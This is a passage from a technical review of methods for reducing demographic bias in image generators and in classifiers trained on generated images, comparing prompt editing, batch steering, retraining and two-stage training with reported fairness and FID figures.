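*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) changes only the prompt. It uses a language model to list the attributes an image generator is likely to fill in by default and the values each could take. It then draws a value at random and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". It does this for every request, whereas developers who build a balanced training set from prompts do it once, before training.

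For the prompt "CEO", 86% of the people Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew were classified as white or Caucasian men. When GPT-4o chose the attributes, no combination of ethnicity and gender exceeded 14%. Twenty people rated images for 50 occupations on a scale of 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, the diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 and the image quality rating stayed the same, but the rating for following the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

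The result depends on which values the language model lists. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" for 21 of 131 occupations and only "female" for 14. With its lists, at least 94% of the nurses were women, the same as without any correction. Sakurai and Sato call this overcorrection, but for gender it looks more like no correction. With GPT-4o's lists, at least 45% of the nurses were men.

### Steering a batch without labels

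Later methods read the model's internal activity to see what an unfinished image is becoming. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, don't even name the groups. Their method, SelfDebias, works as follows:

1. Generate 2,000 images for a prompt and record the activity in the network's narrow middle layer.
2. Train a small network to predict each finished image's CLIP features from that activity.
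3. Sort the predicted features into clusters of similar images.
4. While generating new images, estimate how a batch is spread over the clusters, and adjust the middle layer's activity to make the spread more even.

With two clusters, which matched gender, the gender discrepancy for faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.317 to 0.009. FID improved slightly, from 72.4 to 70.5. The paper reports a discrepancy of 0.227 for *Fair Diffusion* in the same comparison. With more clusters, the racial discrepancy fell only from 0.387 to 0.237, and FID worsened to 87.1. Clusters may not match the groups a developer cares about, and dividing people by race, age and gender at once produces overlapping groups.

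d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, let the developer name the groups in ordinary sentences. They train a small network, called an adapter, once for each generator. It predicts the features that the finished image will have in an image-text model similar to CLIP. To define "old", for example, the method subtracts the features of "a photo of a person" from those of "a photo of an old person". An image's score for a group is how far its predicted features point in that group's direction.

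At every step, the method assigns the images in a batch to groups so that each group fills its quota and the total score is as high as possible, then pushes each image towards its group. Shen and colleagues use a similar matching to train a model, but this method leaves the weights unchanged.

The adapter matters because the model determines features such as gender early, while the image is still mostly noise. For eyeglasses in a small model that generates faces, steering with the adapter reduced the discrepancy from 0.573 to 0.32. When d'Audiffret and colleagues applied the image-text model directly to the blurry intermediate image, the discrepancy never fell below 0.489.

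Steering can also reduce variety. In one example, pushing faces towards gender balance left every face looking straight at the camera. The method therefore adds a second push towards unusual images. On a model of celebrity faces, the full method reduced the racial discrepancy from 0.606 to 0.008 and improved FID from 62.8 to 58.0, although each result comes from a single run. The reference set for FID was balanced, so better proportions may account for some of the improvement in FID.

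### Is there a direct comparison?

No published study appears to compare generation-time correction with retraining on a model's own balanced images in the same test. D'Audiffret and colleagues compiled the closest comparison, a table of fairness discrepancies and FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about occupations. It includes the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues and DiffLens, which uses labelled images to find the features inside the network that carry an attribute, then edits them.

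| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99.2–119.9 |
| Steering (d'Audiffret and colleagues) | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 110.6–114.7 |

For gender, a discrepancy of 0.050 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, and 0.200 to about 64 to 36. Fine-tuning was therefore much better on gender, and it was about equal on race. It left age almost unchanged, probably because the model was tuned only toward targets for gender and race. The tuned model's FID was far worse even though its proportions had improved, so the images themselves must have moved away from the reference set.

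This comparison has limits. d'Audiffret and colleagues ran their own method but took the other corrected models' figures from earlier papers that followed the same procedure. More importantly, Shen and colleagues adjust the model with a classifier's gradient instead of training it on a fixed, balanced set. Vardhana and colleagues reject retraining partly because earlier work found it harms diversity and image quality, but they don't test a retrained model.

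### Requirements and costs

The requirements differ more clearly than the results do.

| Method | Real photographs | Information about groups | Access to the model | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | All the training data and a reference set | None beyond the reference set | Trains a new one | None |
| Changing the prompt | None | A language model's list | Prompts only | A language-model request for each new prompt |
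| Steering with text | None | Descriptions of the groups | Weights | More network predictions at each step |
| Steering a batch | None for a text-to-image model | Sentences or automatic clusters | Weights and internal activity | Gradient calculations at each step |
| Retraining on balanced output | None | A classifier or prompts | Its images, plus its latent space for a search | None |

Retraining requires computation before anyone uses the corrected model. The main fine-tuning runs by Shen and colleagues, for example, each used 384 processor-hours. If steering added one second per image on the same hardware, it would use as much computation after about 1.4 million images. A popular image service could generate that many quickly, but a research group might never do so.

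Retraining also suits a model that other people will download. Anyone who runs it gets the corrected proportions without extra software, whereas users can easily leave out a separate steering program. Steering is more convenient when the target changes, because a developer can set new proportions for each request instead of building another dataset. But steering methods that fill quotas within a batch don't directly help a user who asks for a single image.

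None of these methods can reliably produce images of a group that the generator rarely draws. D'Audiffret and colleagues found that male nurses remained hard to generate with Stable Diffusion. They also found that changing the share of people with eyeglasses shifted the share of women, so steering needs the same checks on combined groups as retraining does.

### Training a fair classifier instead

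A developer who wants balanced images only to train a classifier can leave the generator skewed and use prompts or selection to get equal numbers of each group. The usual test of the classifier is worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, found a problem with adding such images to real ones. Suppose a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the training data contain these photographs:

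| Photographs | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 95 | 5 |
| Waterbirds | 5 | 95 |

A developer adds 90 generated landbirds on water and 90 generated waterbirds on land, so that all four groups have 95 images. The background alone no longer predicts the bird. But every generated image with water shows a landbird, while 95% of real photographs with water show waterbirds. If the classifier can recognise generated images by their small flaws, it can combine those flaws with the background to classify 370 of the 380 training images correctly without using any features of the bird. It would then misclassify every real landbird on water.

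Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images can remove the problem completely. Adding generated images doesn't change the real ones, so the background still predicts the bird in the real part of the data.

One proposal is to train the classifier in two stages, first on balanced generated images alone and then on real photographs. The classifier never sees both kinds in the same stage, so it can't learn to treat them differently. On a dataset of dogs and birds in different settings, two-stage training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on real photographs, compared with 30.6% without generated images. Adding a balanced generated set gave 48.9%, and using generated images to fill the gaps between groups gave 59.5%.

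Another experiment separated the effect of balance from the effect of extra images. On celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with no generated images, 69.6% after pretraining on generated images with the original skew, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones. Balance accounted for just over half the gain, a larger share than in the face-recognition experiments by Chang and colleagues.

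### Few examples, again

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the two stages but made the generated images more like the real ones. They sorted each group's photographs into clusters of similar images and fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion on each cluster. After pretraining the classifier on the generated images, they fine-tuned only its last layer on the photographs, so that the original skew was less likely to return.

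They compared this with GroupDRO, which trains on real photographs and gives more weight to the groups the classifier handles worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original datasets and on versions in which 99.9% of the photographs fit the stereotyped pattern.

| Dataset | GroupDRO, original | Generated images, original | GroupDRO, 99.9% | Generated images, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
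| Birds | 91.4% | 88.1% | 23.5% | 84.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 88.9% | 84.1% | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Gender across ages | 81.6% | 76.0% | 30.5% | 60.5% |

The GroupDRO results are the clearest evidence here on when weights stop working. GroupDRO did better than generated images on the original bird data, even though the smallest group had only 56 photographs. With almost no examples, it failed on all three datasets. However, the classifiers had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, so 56 photographs probably wouldn't be enough to train a generator from scratch.

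In the extreme versions, Stable Diffusion's earlier training supplied the missing information. Basu and colleagues generated blond men by changing the prompt for copies fine-tuned on blond women. A GAN trained only on the skewed photographs would lack that information. The method failed more often for young girls, sometimes producing boys or images unlike the dataset.

It also takes a lot of compute, since the celebrity dataset needed 80 fine-tuned copies of the generator, one for each of 20 clusters in each of four groups. Generating more images didn't help much. On the bird dataset, going from 5,000 to 20,000 images raised worst-group accuracy by only one point.

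Mixing real and generated images in a single stage again did harm, reducing worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 48.3% on celebrity faces and from 88.1% to 77.9% on birds. But Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, had more success with a single stage. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on individual photographs, then used it to generate images of the same object in an unusual setting. Adding 229,000 of these images raised worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2% on a dataset of objects in different settings. Adding the same number of images from ordinary prompts lowered it to 33.5%.

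A close match between generated images and photographs may help make mixing safe, but it doesn't fully explain when mixing works. Basu and colleagues also designed their generated images to match the photographs, and mixing still failed. Another method that Liang and colleagues tested generated images that a classifier found difficult, and it reached 49.2% without copying individual photographs.

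### Could the same clue mislead a generator?

In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the old GAN's flaws can't be a clue to which images are synthetic, because every image in the retraining set is generated. The new GAN may still copy those flaws.

Synthetic flaws could become tied to race if a developer keeps the photographs to limit model collapse and adds generated images only for the rare group. To match FFHQ's 67,200 other faces, the 2,800 photographs of Black people would need 64,400 generated ones, so 96% of the Black faces would be synthetic and all the others would be real. A generator trained on this mixture would learn to produce Black faces with synthetic flaws and less variety, although the group shares would look perfect. A group classifier, which unlike the generator predicts labels, might also learn from the same mixture to treat those flaws as a sign of race, which would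 distort the measured shares. No published experiment seems to have tested either effect.

The two-stage remedy doesn't transfer directly to generators. A classifier can finish training on skewed photographs and keep much of what it learned from the balanced set, but a generator learns the proportions themselves, so finishing on skewed photographs would tend to bring the bias back. It might help to label each training image as real or generated, then use the "real" label when generating images with the finished model. Choi and colleagues tried something similar, labelling each photograph by whether it came from the skewed or the reference dataset, but this didn't correct the bias as intended.

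A developer could also use the same ratio of real to generated images in every group, so that synthetic flaws no longer indicate race. In a set of 50,000 Black faces and 50,000 others, each half would contain only 2,800 photographs, and the developer would have to discard 96% of the photographs of people who aren't Black.
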